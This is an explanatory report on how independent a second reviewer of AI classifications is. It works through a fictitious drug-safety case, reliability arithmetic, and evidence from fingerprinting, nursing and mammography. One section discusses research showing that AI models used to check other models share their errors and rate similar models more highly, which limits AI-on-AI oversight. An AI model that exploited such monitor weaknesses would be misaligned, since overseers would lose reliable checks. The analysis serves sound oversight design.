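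Peer checking is a different practice. In *Human Performance Tool Spotlight*, a practitioner defines it as two people working together at the same time and place, before and during an action, to prevent an error. They agree that both the action and the component are correct. This is the better method for an action that nobody can undo, because a colleague beside the operator can stop him from closing the wrong valve. But because the two look at the same things and discuss them, one can easily adopt the other's misunderstanding.

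In the drug company's office, peer checking would mean two reviewers at one screen. They would probably catch a slip, such as a click on the wrong button, but would be less likely to catch a misreading of the letter that seemed natural to both.

DOE justifies independent verification on the grounds that two operators are unlikely to make the same mistake independently. This argument works for valves, but it may not hold when an AI system has labelled the case first. If the AI wrongly marks a letter "non-serious" and two reviewers both see that label, they can make the same mistake even if they work in different buildings and never speak to each other. The company therefore has to separate the reviewers from the AI's label as well as from each other.

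### No reward for agreeing

For disability benefits, the US rule on benefit plans also bars a plan from basing hiring, pay, promotion or dismissal on how likely someone is to support denying benefits. The ban covers outside medical experts as well as the plan's own staff. A separate federal regulation applies almost the same ban to most employee health plans.

The wording covers the result of a review but not its speed, which leaves a gap. At the drug company, agreeing with "non-serious" is quicker than changing the label, so a bonus for each closed report or a daily target would reward agreement, even if nobody at the company intended that.

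Paying reviewers for each error they find gives them a reason to override correct labels, so it is better to pay them the same whatever they conclude. The company still needs some control over how long reviews take, but it could base staffing on how long a careful reading takes and leave individual speed out of pay decisions.

In the US bank guidance on models, "effective challenge" requires reviewers to have independence, expertise and the standing to get a model changed. The Federal Reserve also mentions conflicts of interest that arise when a model's builders and validators have reporting lines with different incentives.

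Standing matters because a reviewer can be free to disagree and still have no effect. If the drug company's second reviewer can only send a comment to the first reviewer, who may ignore it, her independence won't help patients. Internal auditors have a similar problem when they criticise a powerful manager. The Chartered IIA, their professional body in the UK and Ireland, advises that internal audit should typically report directly to the board or its audit committee, and that auditors should have unrestricted access to the records and people they need.

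### What should a blind reviewer be allowed to see?

A blind reviewer is less anchored, but she may also know less. For example, the first reviewer may have phoned the patient's doctor and learned that the patient spent a night in hospital, or the AI system may have picked up a sentence on page six that most people would skim. A company that hides everything from before the second review also hides these facts.

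The company can avoid most of this problem by separating the evidence from opinions about it. The second reviewer should get the letter, the medical records and the notes of any telephone call, but she shouldn't see the AI's label, its score or the first reviewer's conclusion until she has recorded her own.

Some material is both evidence and opinion. If the AI has highlighted a sentence, the sentence is part of the letter, but the highlighting shows the second reviewer what the system treated as important. Someone who has already decided that the case is minor may leave the night in hospital out of a note of a telephone call. The company could show her the highlighting later and ask staff to write down the doctor's answers in full.

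Forensic scientists have a similar method called linear sequential unmasking, which Dror and colleagues set out in 2015. An examiner studies the fingerprint or DNA from a crime scene and records her findings before she sees the suspect's. At the drug company, the sequence could be:

1. The second reviewer reads the letter and the other evidence, then records a label and a short reason, which the system locks.
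2. The system shows her the AI's label, any passages it relied on and the first reviewer's finding.
3. She keeps her label or changes it. If she changes it, she records why, and the system keeps both versions.
4. If she and the first reviewer still disagree, a third person decides. Until then, the company treats the report as serious.

The second step gives her the information withheld during her blind review. The third records whether the AI or her colleague persuaded her, which would otherwise be lost. Treating disputed reports as serious suits this company because an unnecessary report to the regulator does less harm than a missed one. A face-recognition system should instead treat a disputed match as no match, as the EU's two-person rule does.

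Some direct evidence on judging first comes from *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022), in which 19 veterinary radiologists looked for abnormalities in animal X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's output were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. They took no longer, but they were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

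Judging first seems to protect reviewers from bad advice but also make them less willing to take good advice. The study was small and looked at a different task, but it is a reason for the company to send every unresolved disagreement to a third person automatically, because reviewers who have committed to an answer may not ask for help.

#### How the AI's label can leak

A review isn't blind if the reviewer can work out the label, even when her screen hides it. If the company sends her only the 8,150 reports that the AI classified as non-serious, she knows the AI's answer for every one. Likewise, if she receives only reports that a colleague has already cleared, she knows the colleague's answer.

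The company could fix this by mixing the 1,850 flagged reports into her pile. At 100 reports a day, she would need 100 working days instead of about 82, but somebody has to look for the 900 false alarms among the flagged reports anyway. Serious reports would also make up one in ten of the reports she reads, instead of one in 163. People still miss many targets at one in ten, as the blood-cell experiment found, but she would at least get regular practice in recognising them.

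### Can another AI model be the second reviewer?

Another AI model can't replace the second person under the EU's rule on face matches, and it can't assist the human review in Colorado. No such rule applies to the drug company's side-effect reports, so the company could use a second model to check the ones that no person will read.

In some ways a second model would be very independent. The company can hide the first model's label by leaving it out of the input. A boss can't pressure the second model, and its reviews won't suffer from boredom after 8,000 letters. But the two models may have learned the same mistakes from similar training data, and hiding the label doesn't stop the second model from repeating them.

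*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar the errors of more than 350 language models were. In one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time on questions with four options. Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, made more similar errors. But the errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when the models came from different companies and had different architectures.

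Buying a second model from a different supplier may not give a company an independent reviewer. The most accurate models, which the company would most want to buy, are also the most likely to be wrong on the same cases.

The 60% figure doesn't apply directly to the drug company because its system has only two labels, so two models that both misclassify a serious report will always give the same wrong answer. The company needs to know how many of the first model's errors the second model also makes. It can find out by giving the second model old reports that the first one misclassified and that experts have since corrected. A supplier's overall accuracy figure isn't enough, since a model could be right on 99% of all reports and wrong on most of the 50 that matter.

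A second model that judges the first one's work, instead of classifying the report afresh, may score that work higher if the two models are similar. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for differences in ability. It also found that models' mistakes were becoming more similar as the models became more capable. Both studies used models that are now out of date. If the trend has continued, today's models are less independent of each other than the ones in the studies, but somebody would have to measure that.

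The drug company might do better with a simpler second system that works differently from the AI. A search for words such as "admitted" or "intensive care" would fail for different reasons, so it might catch some of the 50 missed reports that a second language model would also miss. It would also raise many false alarms and would be a poor replacement for the AI. This is a guess, but the company could easily test it on the same old reports.

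Whichever system the company chooses, it is probably best used to decide which reports a person reads. A reviewer would read the reports on which the two systems disagree, without knowing which system gave which label. She would have far fewer reports to read, and a higher share of them would contain errors. She would still miss reports to which both systems gave the same wrong label, so people would also have to read a sample of the reports on which the systems agree.

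The case for using AI as one reviewer is stronger when the other is a person, as in breast screening at the Stockholm hospital. The radiologist's mistakes come from her own training and tiredness, so she is more likely to catch what the AI misses than a second AI trained on the same data would be.

### Three ways to staff the second review

Suppose the drug company decides that people should do the second review and considers three arrangements.

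In the first case, a colleague from the same team reads each report with the AI's label and the first reviewer's finding on her screen. Both reviewers have the same team leader, who counts how many reports each closes in a day.

In the second, an outside contractor reads the reports in its own office. Its staff see the AI's label but not the first reviewer's finding. The company pays the contractor for each report, and the head of drug safety decides every year whether to renew the contract.

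In the third, the company's quality department does the review, under its own manager and with its own budget. Its reviewers follow the four-step sequence on a mix of flagged and unflagged reports, and they have no individual targets.

| Test | Team colleague | Contractor | Quality department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence of person | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independence of organisation | No | Partly: own managers, but drug safety controls its income | Yes |
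| Independence of information | No | Partly: sees the AI's label | Yes |
| Independence of incentive | No | No | Yes |
| US health-plan appeal rule | Yes, if she doesn't defer to the first finding | Yes, if its staff don't defer | Yes |
| IEEE 1012 | No | No: lacks financial independence | Yes |
| IEC 61508 | Independent person | Independent organisation | Independent department |
| DOE independent verification | Doubtful: starts from the first finding | Doubtful: starts from the AI's label | Yes |
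| Effective challenge | Doubtful: little reason to disagree | No, unless it can get labels changed | Yes, if it has the expertise and can get labels changed |

The contractor gets the highest rating on the IEC 61508 scale, although its staff see the AI's label and earn more by reading faster. The standard is meant for a different kind of assessment, so this isn't a fault in it. But a company could truthfully tell a regulator that the contractor is an independent organisation, and a regulator who asked only about ownership wouldn't learn that the contractor's staff see the AI's label.

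The quality department does best on almost every test, but its staff may know a lot about production records and little about medicine, a weakness the first four rows don't cover. Working apart from the drug-safety team makes them independent of it, but may also leave them unable to recognise a dangerous reaction in a badly written letter. The company would have to train them or hire a clinician into the department, which makes this arrangement more expensive than it looks.

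A company that can't afford a separate department can still improve the first arrangement. It can hide the AI's label and the first reviewer's finding until the colleague has recorded her own answer, mix flagged reports into her pile, and stop counting how many she closes. She would read more slowly. She would also still share a team leader with the first reviewer, so these changes wouldn't protect patients from a leader who wanted fewer serious reports. But she would probably catch more of the AI's errors than the contractor would, because she would read each letter without knowing what the AI had decided.

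## How many more errors does a second reviewer catch?

The fictitious drug company's AI system has labelled 50 serious reports as non-serious. Suppose a reviewer reads every report labelled non-serious and misses 15 of the 50, or 30%. A second reviewer who is just as good might catch ten or eleven of those 15, or none, depending on how often the two reviewers miss the same reports.

### The arithmetic of two reviewers

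Each reviewer misses a share *p* of the errors. If their misses were unrelated, the second reviewer would miss the same share of the errors the first one missed, so the share missed by both would be *p*². With *p* at 0.3, that is 9% of the 50 errors, or 4.5 reports.

In practice the misses overlap, and the overlap adds to *p*². Statisticians measure it with the correlation ρ, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. To get the formula, write 1 when a reviewer misses an error and 0 when she catches it. The share that both miss is the average of the two numbers multiplied together. This equals the product of their separate averages, *p*², plus their covariance, which for two reviewers with the same miss rate is ρ*p*(1 − *p*). So:

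share of errors that both miss = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

Dividing by *p* gives the second reviewer's miss rate on errors the first reviewer missed, *p* + ρ(1 − *p*). She would have this rate if she copied the first reviewer's answer on a share ρ of the reports and judged the rest independently. A reviewer who signs every other report unread and reads the rest carefully, without seeing the first reviewer's answers, therefore has a ρ of 0.5.

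The formula assumes that one reviewer's objection is enough to stop the AI's label, which is true if the company treats disputed reports as serious. The assumption also holds under the EU's rule on face matches, where a false match leads to action only if both people wrongly confirm it.

Two reviewers can make the same mistakes without communicating, because some reports are harder than others. Suppose that 25 of the 50 missed reports are hard and 25 are easy, and that each reviewer misses 50% of the hard ones and 10% of the easy ones. Each reviewer still misses 30% overall. But even if they work separately, both will miss 25% of the hard reports and 1% of the easy ones. That is 6.5 reports, instead of the 4.5 expected if their errors were independent, and gives a ρ of about 0.19. Hiding the AI's label and the first reviewer's finding can't remove this part of the dependence. A second reviewer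 with different training, or one who telephones the patient's doctor, might reduce it.

### Five levels of dependence

Engineers who estimate the risk of nuclear accidents have worked on this problem for decades because power-plant operators often check each other's work. Their standard reference is NUREG/CR-1278, a handbook written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In its first published draft, *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, Swain and Guttmann (1980) warn that naively assuming that errors are independent can make human error look much less dangerous than it is.

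In one example, an operator has to reopen two neighbouring valves after maintenance, and the system works if either is open. He forgets a valve of this type one time in 100. If the two mistakes are independent, he will forget both valves one time in 10,000. If he always forgets both when he forgets one, that rises to one time in 100, which is a hundred times as often.

The handbook has five levels of dependence, each with a formula for the chance that a second task fails when the first has failed. Yang and Park (2026) reproduce the formulas in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (THERP is the handbook's method). The table applies the formulas to the drug company's two reviewers.

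| Dependence | ρ | Second reviewer's miss rate on errors the first missed | That rate when *p* = 0.3 | Reports she passes, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | *p* | 30% | 4.5 |
| Low | 1/20 | (1 + 19*p*)/20 | 33.5% | About 5 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | (1 + 6*p*)/7 | 40% | 6 |
| High | 1/2 | (1 + *p*)/2 | 65% | 9.75 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 100% | 15 |

The ρ column is correct only if both reviewers have the same miss rate. If their rates differ, the second reviewer's own rate goes into the handbook's formulas, and the fractions 1/20, 1/7 and 1/2 are no longer exactly correlations.

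Moderate dependence between the two reviewers does little harm, since they miss only one and a half more errors than they would with no dependence. High dependence adds almost four more, so that together they miss 9.75 of the 50 errors. A single reviewer would do equally well if more time or better training cut her miss rate from 30% to 19.5%.

These levels are less precise than they look. According to Yang and Park, the handbook gave no documented technical basis for its values and recommended revising them as data became available, but engineers have used them unchanged for more than four decades. Yang and Park have begun to estimate dependence from experiments in which students started up a simulated nuclear plant. Their estimates for the eight pairs of actions they list range from about 20% to 100%. Each estimate rests on only one or two trials in which both actions failed, and the same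 student performed both. A weak student would tend to fail at both, so two different people could be less dependent than these figures suggest.

A company can use the same method on its own reviewers if it has a set of AI errors that experts have already corrected. It takes the second reviewer's miss rate on the errors that the first reviewer missed, subtracts her miss rate on all the errors, and divides by one minus that overall rate. If she missed 9 of the 15 errors that the first reviewer missed, and 30% of all the errors, the result is (0.6 − 0.3)/0.7, or about 0.43, which is close to high dependence. With only 15 cases, one more or one fewer missed report changes the result by almost 0.1.

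### Two people watching the same automated system

The best-known experiment on whether a second person reduces automation bias found no benefit. In *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000), pairs were as likely as people working alone to miss events that an automated aid didn't announce and to follow its wrong instructions.

Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. In it, 144 students flew simulated flights, 48 of them alone and 96 in two-person crews. An aid told them when to respond to a gauge or a point on the map. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions, but the gauges and map were always right, and the students knew this. In the crews, the pilot pressed all the buttons, while the co-pilot helped watch the screen and did multiplication problems to simulate other duties.

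On average, students missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or 31%, almost the same rate as in the drug company example. If two people had each missed 31% independently, a crew would have missed about 10%, or 0.6 events. With 48 crews, Skitka would very probably have detected a drop that large, but found no significant difference. This is strong evidence that crew members' misses were not independent in this setting, though a small benefit from the second person could have gone unnoticed.

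The events were easy to see. In another experiment in the same report, students with no aid missed an average of 0.18 of six such events, compared with 2.44 for students who had one. The lack of an alert from the aid seems to have led people to stop checking the gauges, and a co-pilot who also gets no alert is likely to react the same way.

This arrangement is closer to two reviewers sharing a screen than to a blind second review. The co-pilots were also busy, and none of the participants was a professional. Teaching students about automation bias helped more than adding a second person, cutting the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six. But it had no effect on the number of events they missed, and the drug company's 50 unflagged reports are the same kind of error.

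### Double-checking medicines

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a high-risk medicine before a patient receives it. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines with one nurse checking and 2.12 with two. The researchers who made that comparison doubted that such a small difference mattered clinically.

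If the second check caused the whole difference, the second nurse stopped 29% of the errors that would otherwise have reached a patient and missed the other 71%. If each nurse alone misses 30% of errors, that would mean a ρ of about 0.59, slightly worse than the handbook's high dependence. If each misses fewer, ρ would have to be higher. The calculation also assumes that the first nurse was as careful with a colleague as she was alone, which may not be true.

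Other comparisons are less informative. *Medication safety in acute care in Australia* describes a hospital that let a single nurse check medicines that had previously required two nurses. Staff reported four errors in the seven months after the change and five in the same months of the previous year. These reports are too few to show that the second check made no difference, and they leave out errors that nobody noticed.

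A systematic review found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking, according to *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units*. Most of the studies in the review either didn't define independent double-checking or didn't examine whether nurses did it. A weak result could therefore mean that a proper second check prevents few additional errors, or that many of the second checks were skipped or weren't independent.

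Two papers give some support to the second explanation. In a simulation described in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, participants carried out a median of one of the seven items in a double-check. They checked the dose most often, but only 48% did so. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the reasons staff skip or shorten the check. It also warns that a completed record doesn't prove that the second nurse checked independently, because she may only have confirmed what her colleague told her. ρ measures this kind of copying. If the drug company's second reviewer copied half of the answers, she would pass 9.75 of the 15 errors, even if she checked the other half independently.

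### Fingerprints: when the verifier knows the answer

Fingerprint laboratories have long had a match verified by a second examiner, who usually knows the first examiner's conclusion. In the Brandon Mayfield case, several skilled examiners confirmed the same error.

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent images of it to the FBI. An FBI computer searched a database and returned 20 candidate prints. The fourth belonged to Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. One FBI examiner decided that the print from the bag was his, a second verified the match, and the head of their unit agreed.

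In April the Spanish police told the FBI that their own comparison was negative. The FBI stood by its conclusion and arrested Mayfield on 6 May. On 19 May a court-appointed outside examiner confirmed the match. The same day, the Spanish police told the FBI that the print belonged to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. Mayfield left custody the next day, and the FBI later withdrew the identification and apologised.

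If each of the four examiners had had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of declaring a false match, all four would have done so once in a trillion comparisons. Their errors clearly had common causes. One was the computer search, which picks out the most similar prints from millions of people, so any wrong candidate it returns is likely to be unusually hard to tell from the right one. All four examiners compared the same misleadingly similar pair, which was the equivalent of a hard report in the drug company example.

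Another common cause was that the later examiners knew the earlier conclusion. An international panel convened by the FBI found that this knowledge had tainted the verification. The outside examiner was independent in most respects, since he had a different employer and no obvious reason to please the FBI, but he also knew its conclusion.

Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) gave each of five experienced examiners a pair of prints and said it was the pair that the FBI had wrongly matched to Mayfield. It was actually a pair that the same examiner had declared a match about five years earlier. Although told to ignore the background, four of the five abandoned their earlier conclusion. Three said that the prints didn't match, and one couldn't decide. The sample was very small, and the story pushed the examiners towards rejecting a match, whereas a verifier usually feels pressure to confirm one.

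In a larger experiment with more mixed results, Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009) told some participants what another examiner had concluded, and some of those conclusions were wrong. Novices tended to follow the wrong conclusions. Professional examiners became more cautious, giving fewer definite answers and making fewer errors than professionals who were not told another examiner's conclusion. However, they knew they were in a study, which may have made them more cautious than an examiner verifying a respected colleague's work in ordinary practice.

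The best evidence for blind verification comes from Ulery and colleagues (2011), who had 169 examiners compare fingerprints without seeing each other's answers. Examiners declared a false match in 0.1% of comparisons between prints from different people, and wrongly excluded 7.5% of true matches. No two examiners made the same false match, so a blind second examination would have caught all of them. It would also have caught most but not all of the wrong exclusions, presumably because some pairs were hard for everyone. Only five examiners made any false matches, so the study doesn't prove that two blind examiners never make the same one.

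### Breast screening with AI as one of the readers

The largest recent studies of AI and double reading are in breast screening. They mostly test adding AI to two human readers or replacing one of them with AI, so they provide less evidence about a second human reader than their size suggests.

#### MASAI: one reader for most women, two for the rest

In MASAI, a Swedish trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, the system sent each mammogram to one or two radiologists according to risk and helped them detect suspicious areas. Earlier results showed 44% less reading workload and 29% more cancers detected, according to ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

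Some of the extra cancers found at screening might never have caused harm, so finding more doesn't prove that a programme misses fewer dangerous ones. The main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a screening that found nothing and the next one due. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

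| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. That upper limit is just below the 20% increase the trial was designed to rule out. The trial therefore supports the claim that AI-supported screening is about as safe as double reading, but gives weaker evidence that it prevents interval cancers.

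The AI group lost a second reader for the low-risk mammograms and gained a detection tool for all of them, so the tool may have made up for cancers that the second reader would have caught. The result therefore doesn't show that the second radiologist added nothing. To separate the two effects, researchers would need a third group in which every woman had both the tool and two readers.

#### PRAIM: two readers plus AI

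*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. Two radiologists read every woman's mammograms, and a woman counted in the AI group if at least one of them used the AI viewer.

The viewer marked the least suspicious mammograms "normal". For the most suspicious ones, the radiologist read the images first, and if she found nothing, a "safety net" alert showed her where to look again. The drug company could similarly have its second reviewers judge first, although here the second opinion came from software.

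After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the other group, and a similar share of women were recalled for further tests. Radiologists saw 2,233 safety-net alerts and accepted 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Those diagnoses made up 12% of the cancers found in the AI group, although a second radiologist might have caught some of them without the alert.

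Radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the groups weren't randomly assigned. They used it more often on mammograms that looked normal, and the researchers had to correct for this. At least one author is affiliated with Vara, the company that makes the software. The result is encouraging but less secure than one from a randomised trial.

PRAIM also has some evidence on people catching an AI system's misses. In the AI group, the software marked 154,891 mammograms "normal". Radiologists still recalled 1,905 of these women, and 20 of them had cancer. These figures don't show how many of the 20 cancers the first radiologist caught and how many needed the second. The count of 20 also excludes any cancers that the software and both radiologists missed.

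#### Replacing the second person in a simulation

A British study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to comparing a human second reader with an AI one. It tested a Google system on old mammograms from 115,973 women at five NHS services. At four of the services, the human second reader could see the first reader's opinion.

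The first readers' decisions alone would have detected 7.54 cancers per 1,000 women. Second readers and arbitration raised this to 8.03, or about one more cancer for every 2,000 women. The gain may be small because second readers could see the first readers' opinions and often agreed with them, but the study can't show that this was the reason.

The researchers then simulated replacing the second human with the AI system. The human-AI pair caught 231 cancers that the two humans missed, and missed 40 that they caught. The formula predicts this result if an AI system's misses overlap less with a radiologist's than a second radiologist's would. But overlap can't explain the whole gain, because the AI system also flagged more women than the first readers did (6.5% against 5.5%). In the simulation, nobody acted on the AI's findings, and the number of cases for arbitration rose by 60%. Arbitrators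 working with real patients might have rejected some of the cancers that only the AI flagged.

The drug company's reviewers are looking for errors that its AI has already made, so the AI can't help with those 50 reports the way a screening AI helps a radiologist who has overlooked a tumour. The screening studies give good reason to add an AI system to human readers, but none of them measures how many more of an AI system's errors a second human catches after the first has checked the AI's work.

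### How a second check can weaken the first

The calculations so far assume that a reviewer misses the same share of errors whether or not somebody checks the case after her. But she may be less careful if she knows that a colleague will check it. Psychologists call this social loafing, and it affects mental as well as physical work. Skitka cites a 1989 study by Harkins and Szymanski in which people in groups of three thought of only 75% as many uses for an object as they did alone. When the task was to watch a screen for brief flashes, the groups made more than twice as many errors.

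A reviewer with a long queue could reasonably decide to spend less time on each report if a second reviewer will also check it. When she works alone, each additional error she catches is one fewer for patients to suffer from. If an equally good and independent colleague would catch 70% of whatever she misses, each additional catch prevents only 0.3 errors on average. The better and more independent the second reviewer is, the more tempting it becomes to spend less time.

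The second reviewer also has reasons to relax, since she may trust her colleague and there are fewer errors left to find. If the first reviewer corrects 35 of the 50 missed reports and changes nothing else, the second will be looking for 15 errors among 8,115 reports, or one in 541, compared with one in 163 for the first reviewer. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so her miss rate will probably be above 30% even if she is just as skilled. Mixing flagged reports into her pile would reduce this problem.

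Having another person present can also improve performance, a possibility Skitka considered before running the crew experiment. The crews did no better or worse than people working alone. Their results can't show whether both members overlooked the same events or each watched less carefully, because either would produce the same number of missed events.

The formula gives a rough idea of how much carelessness would cancel the benefit of a second review. With zero dependence, both reviewers' miss rates would have to rise from 30% to about 55% before the pair missed as many errors as one reviewer working alone at 30%. With high dependence, a rise to 42% would be enough. The company therefore has to measure both reviewers' miss rates while they work under the new arrangement, and can't rely on a rate it measured before introducing the second review.

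## Which classifications are worth a second review?

Where no rule requires a second reviewer, the drug company has to decide which labels to send to one. It should consider how much harm a wrong label would do, whether anyone could undo that harm, which kind of error causes it, how likely the label is to be wrong, and whether the person affected could find out and object.

Whether a classification is worth a second review depends on both how severe an error would be and how likely it is. A one-in-500 chance of missing a fatal reaction may justify a second reviewer even when a one-in-ten chance of misfiling a rash doesn't. The AI system's overall accuracy is a poor guide to the likelihood of an error in a particular letter, because some letters are much harder to classify than others. A badly scanned letter about a new medicine is probably more likely to be mislabeled than a doctor's typed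 letter about a familiar one.

Whether a mistake can be reversed mostly affects when the second review should happen. A bank can correct a wrongly refused loan after a complaint, but nobody can undo a search of the wrong man, so the second reviewer has to check that classification before officers act.

The second reviewer should check whichever classification does more harm when it is wrong. A shop that uses face recognition should double-check its matches, while the drug company should double-check its "non-serious" labels. If both kinds of error can do serious harm, as in decisions about disability benefits, the organisation can't reduce the work by checking only one classification.

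Official advice uses similar factors but doesn't always lead to the same cases. New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation advises regulators that human involvement matters most in licensing, enforcement and any decision that someone may appeal or challenge. That makes sense for the first reviewer, who has to be able to explain and defend the decision. But the possibility of an appeal weakens the case for a second reviewer, because an appeal already brings in another person. The ministry also lists sorting applications by risk among the lower-risk uses of AI, though an application wrongly sorted as low-risk may get little attention from anyone.

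The Financial Stability Board (FSB) sets international standards for financial regulation. Its October 2026 guidance ties the intensity of human oversight to the importance and risk of each use and to the AI's autonomy, complexity and explainability, according to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026).

### What a second review is worth

The first reviewer has corrected 35 of the 50 missed reports, so 15 errors remain among the 8,115 reports still labelled non-serious. Suppose each missed report costs an average of £20,000 in harm to patients and trouble with the regulator, and a second review costs £15. An independent second reviewer catches 70% of the remaining errors, and a highly dependent one catches 35%.

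| | Independent reviewer | Highly dependent reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, out of 15 | 10.5 | 5.25 |
| Harm avoided | £210,000 | £105,000 |
| Harm avoided per report read | About £26 | About £13 |
| Cost per report read | £15 | £15 |
| Overall gain or loss | £88,275 gain | £16,725 loss |

Even if the two reviewers had the same skill and salary, only the independent one would be worth paying. The company could spend up to £13 more per report to make a highly dependent reviewer independent, and hiding the AI's label from her should cost far less.

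This result depends on how much a missed report costs. Below about £11,600, neither reviewer is worth the fee of £15 a report, and above about £23,200 both are. Between those two figures, only the independent reviewer is worth the fee, because that reviewer catches twice as many errors.

The £20,000 is invented, and a real company would struggle to find its own figure. Regulators have the same problem. The draft impact assessment for the UK regulator's guidance on automated decisions, the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), focuses mainly on effects the regulator hasn't put a monetary value on, because the evidence is limited. A company can instead ask whether preventing one missed report is worth £11,600, which is what it would pay per error caught if the independent reviewer read the whole pile.

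#### Correct labels that the reviewer overturns

The table leaves out the second reviewer's mistakes. If she wrongly changes 2% of the 8,100 correct labels, and each of those 162 mistakes costs £200 in extra work and unnecessary reporting, the total is £32,400, or about £4 a report. The independent reviewer is still worth employing, but the gain falls to £55,875. The gain disappears if she wrongly changes about 5.4%.

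At 2%, the reviewer corrects ten or eleven labels and changes 162 correct ones to wrong ones, so there are more wrong labels after her review than before. Her review is worthwhile only because a missed serious report is a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary alarm. In a field where the two errors were about equally bad, a reviewer with this record would do more harm than good, however independent she was.

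### Choosing the cases

The company can review only some of the reports. Suppose it can identify a tenth of them that contains half of the 15 errors. An independent review of a report in that tenth would be worth about £129, and a highly dependent one about £65. In the other nine tenths, even an independent review would be worth only about £14, slightly less than it costs. Choosing cases well could therefore matter more than the reviewer's independence, but every selection method misses some errors.

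#### By the AI's confidence

The company could send every report with an AI confidence score below a threshold to a second reviewer. This works if low scores tend to go with wrong labels. It misses confident errors, because reports with high scores don't go to the second reviewer, who might have noticed the mistake.

*Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026), a study of AI in public services, found that small changes to the software can also alter how many cases reach a reviewer. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, sorted 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. Yorke compared eight setups that varied things such as the instructions and examples given to the model. The setups were almost equally accurate, matching the topics chosen by human coders between 68.2% and 70.3% of the time.

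Yorke then calculated how many labels a human would review if an office sent her every label with a score below 0.99. She would have received 41.0% of the labels under one setup and 0.9%, or about 11 labels, under another that made the model reason step by step before answering. About 370 labels that differed from the human coding would not have reached her.

The default setup did better. It would have sent 36.0% of labels to the reviewer, and the labels it did not send matched the human coding 83.6% of the time, compared with 69.6% for all its labels. About a third of its mismatches would still have gone unreviewed.

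The routing was hypothetical and no reviewers took part, so the study can't show how many errors reviewers would have caught. Yorke also warns that the score in the step-by-step setup may come from a point in the text before the final answer, so the study doesn't show that reasoning makes models overconfident. But an office with the same software could truthfully say that a person reviews its uncertain cases even if hardly any cases reached that person. Yorke examined 37 British and EU policy documents and found that they call for human oversight but don't consistently call for organisations to report how they route cases to reviewers.

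#### By disagreement

A second method is to run two systems and review the cases where they differ. In Yorke's experiment, the eight setups disagreed on 291 of the 1,199 questions that all of them labeled. On another 191, all eight gave the same label, but the human coders had chosen a different one. Those 191 made up more than half of the default setup's mismatches, and a reviewer who read only the disputed questions would have seen none of them.

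Some of the 191 may be the coders' mistakes, or questions that fit two topics. The setups also used the same model, so they were likely to make the same errors. A language model and a simple word search should have fewer errors in common, but comparing them will still miss cases where both are wrong in the same way.

#### By random sample

A random sample can include errors where the AI classifications were confident and unanimous, but with errors this rare, even a sample of 400 of the 8,115 reports would contain none almost half the time.

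Random sampling is a poor way to protect individual patients, and the UK regulator doesn't count spot checks as human involvement in the decisions nobody checked. The main use of random sampling is to estimate how much the other methods miss, which those methods can't be used to measure.

#### By outcome

The company could also select cases by what happens if the label stands. An insurer might require a second review of every refusal, and a bank might require one for every large payment. The FSB's June draft included human approval for high-risk actions, such as transactions above certain thresholds, according to TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026).

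This rule assigns reviewers where mistakes would do serious harm, and staff can apply it without relying on the AI's estimate of its own confidence. But it misses errors whose outcome looks harmless. The drug company does very little after a "non-serious" label, so a rule based on drastic action would never select any of the 15 missed reports. A payment threshold also misses fraud made up of many small payments.

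A sensible plan for this company would be to give a second review to every report about a medicine with known dangerous effects, every report on which the AI and a word search disagree, and a modest random sample of the rest. The company should identify those medicines from its own records rather than rely on the AI's judgement of how serious a report is, since that judgement may be wrong.

### The case against relying on reviewers

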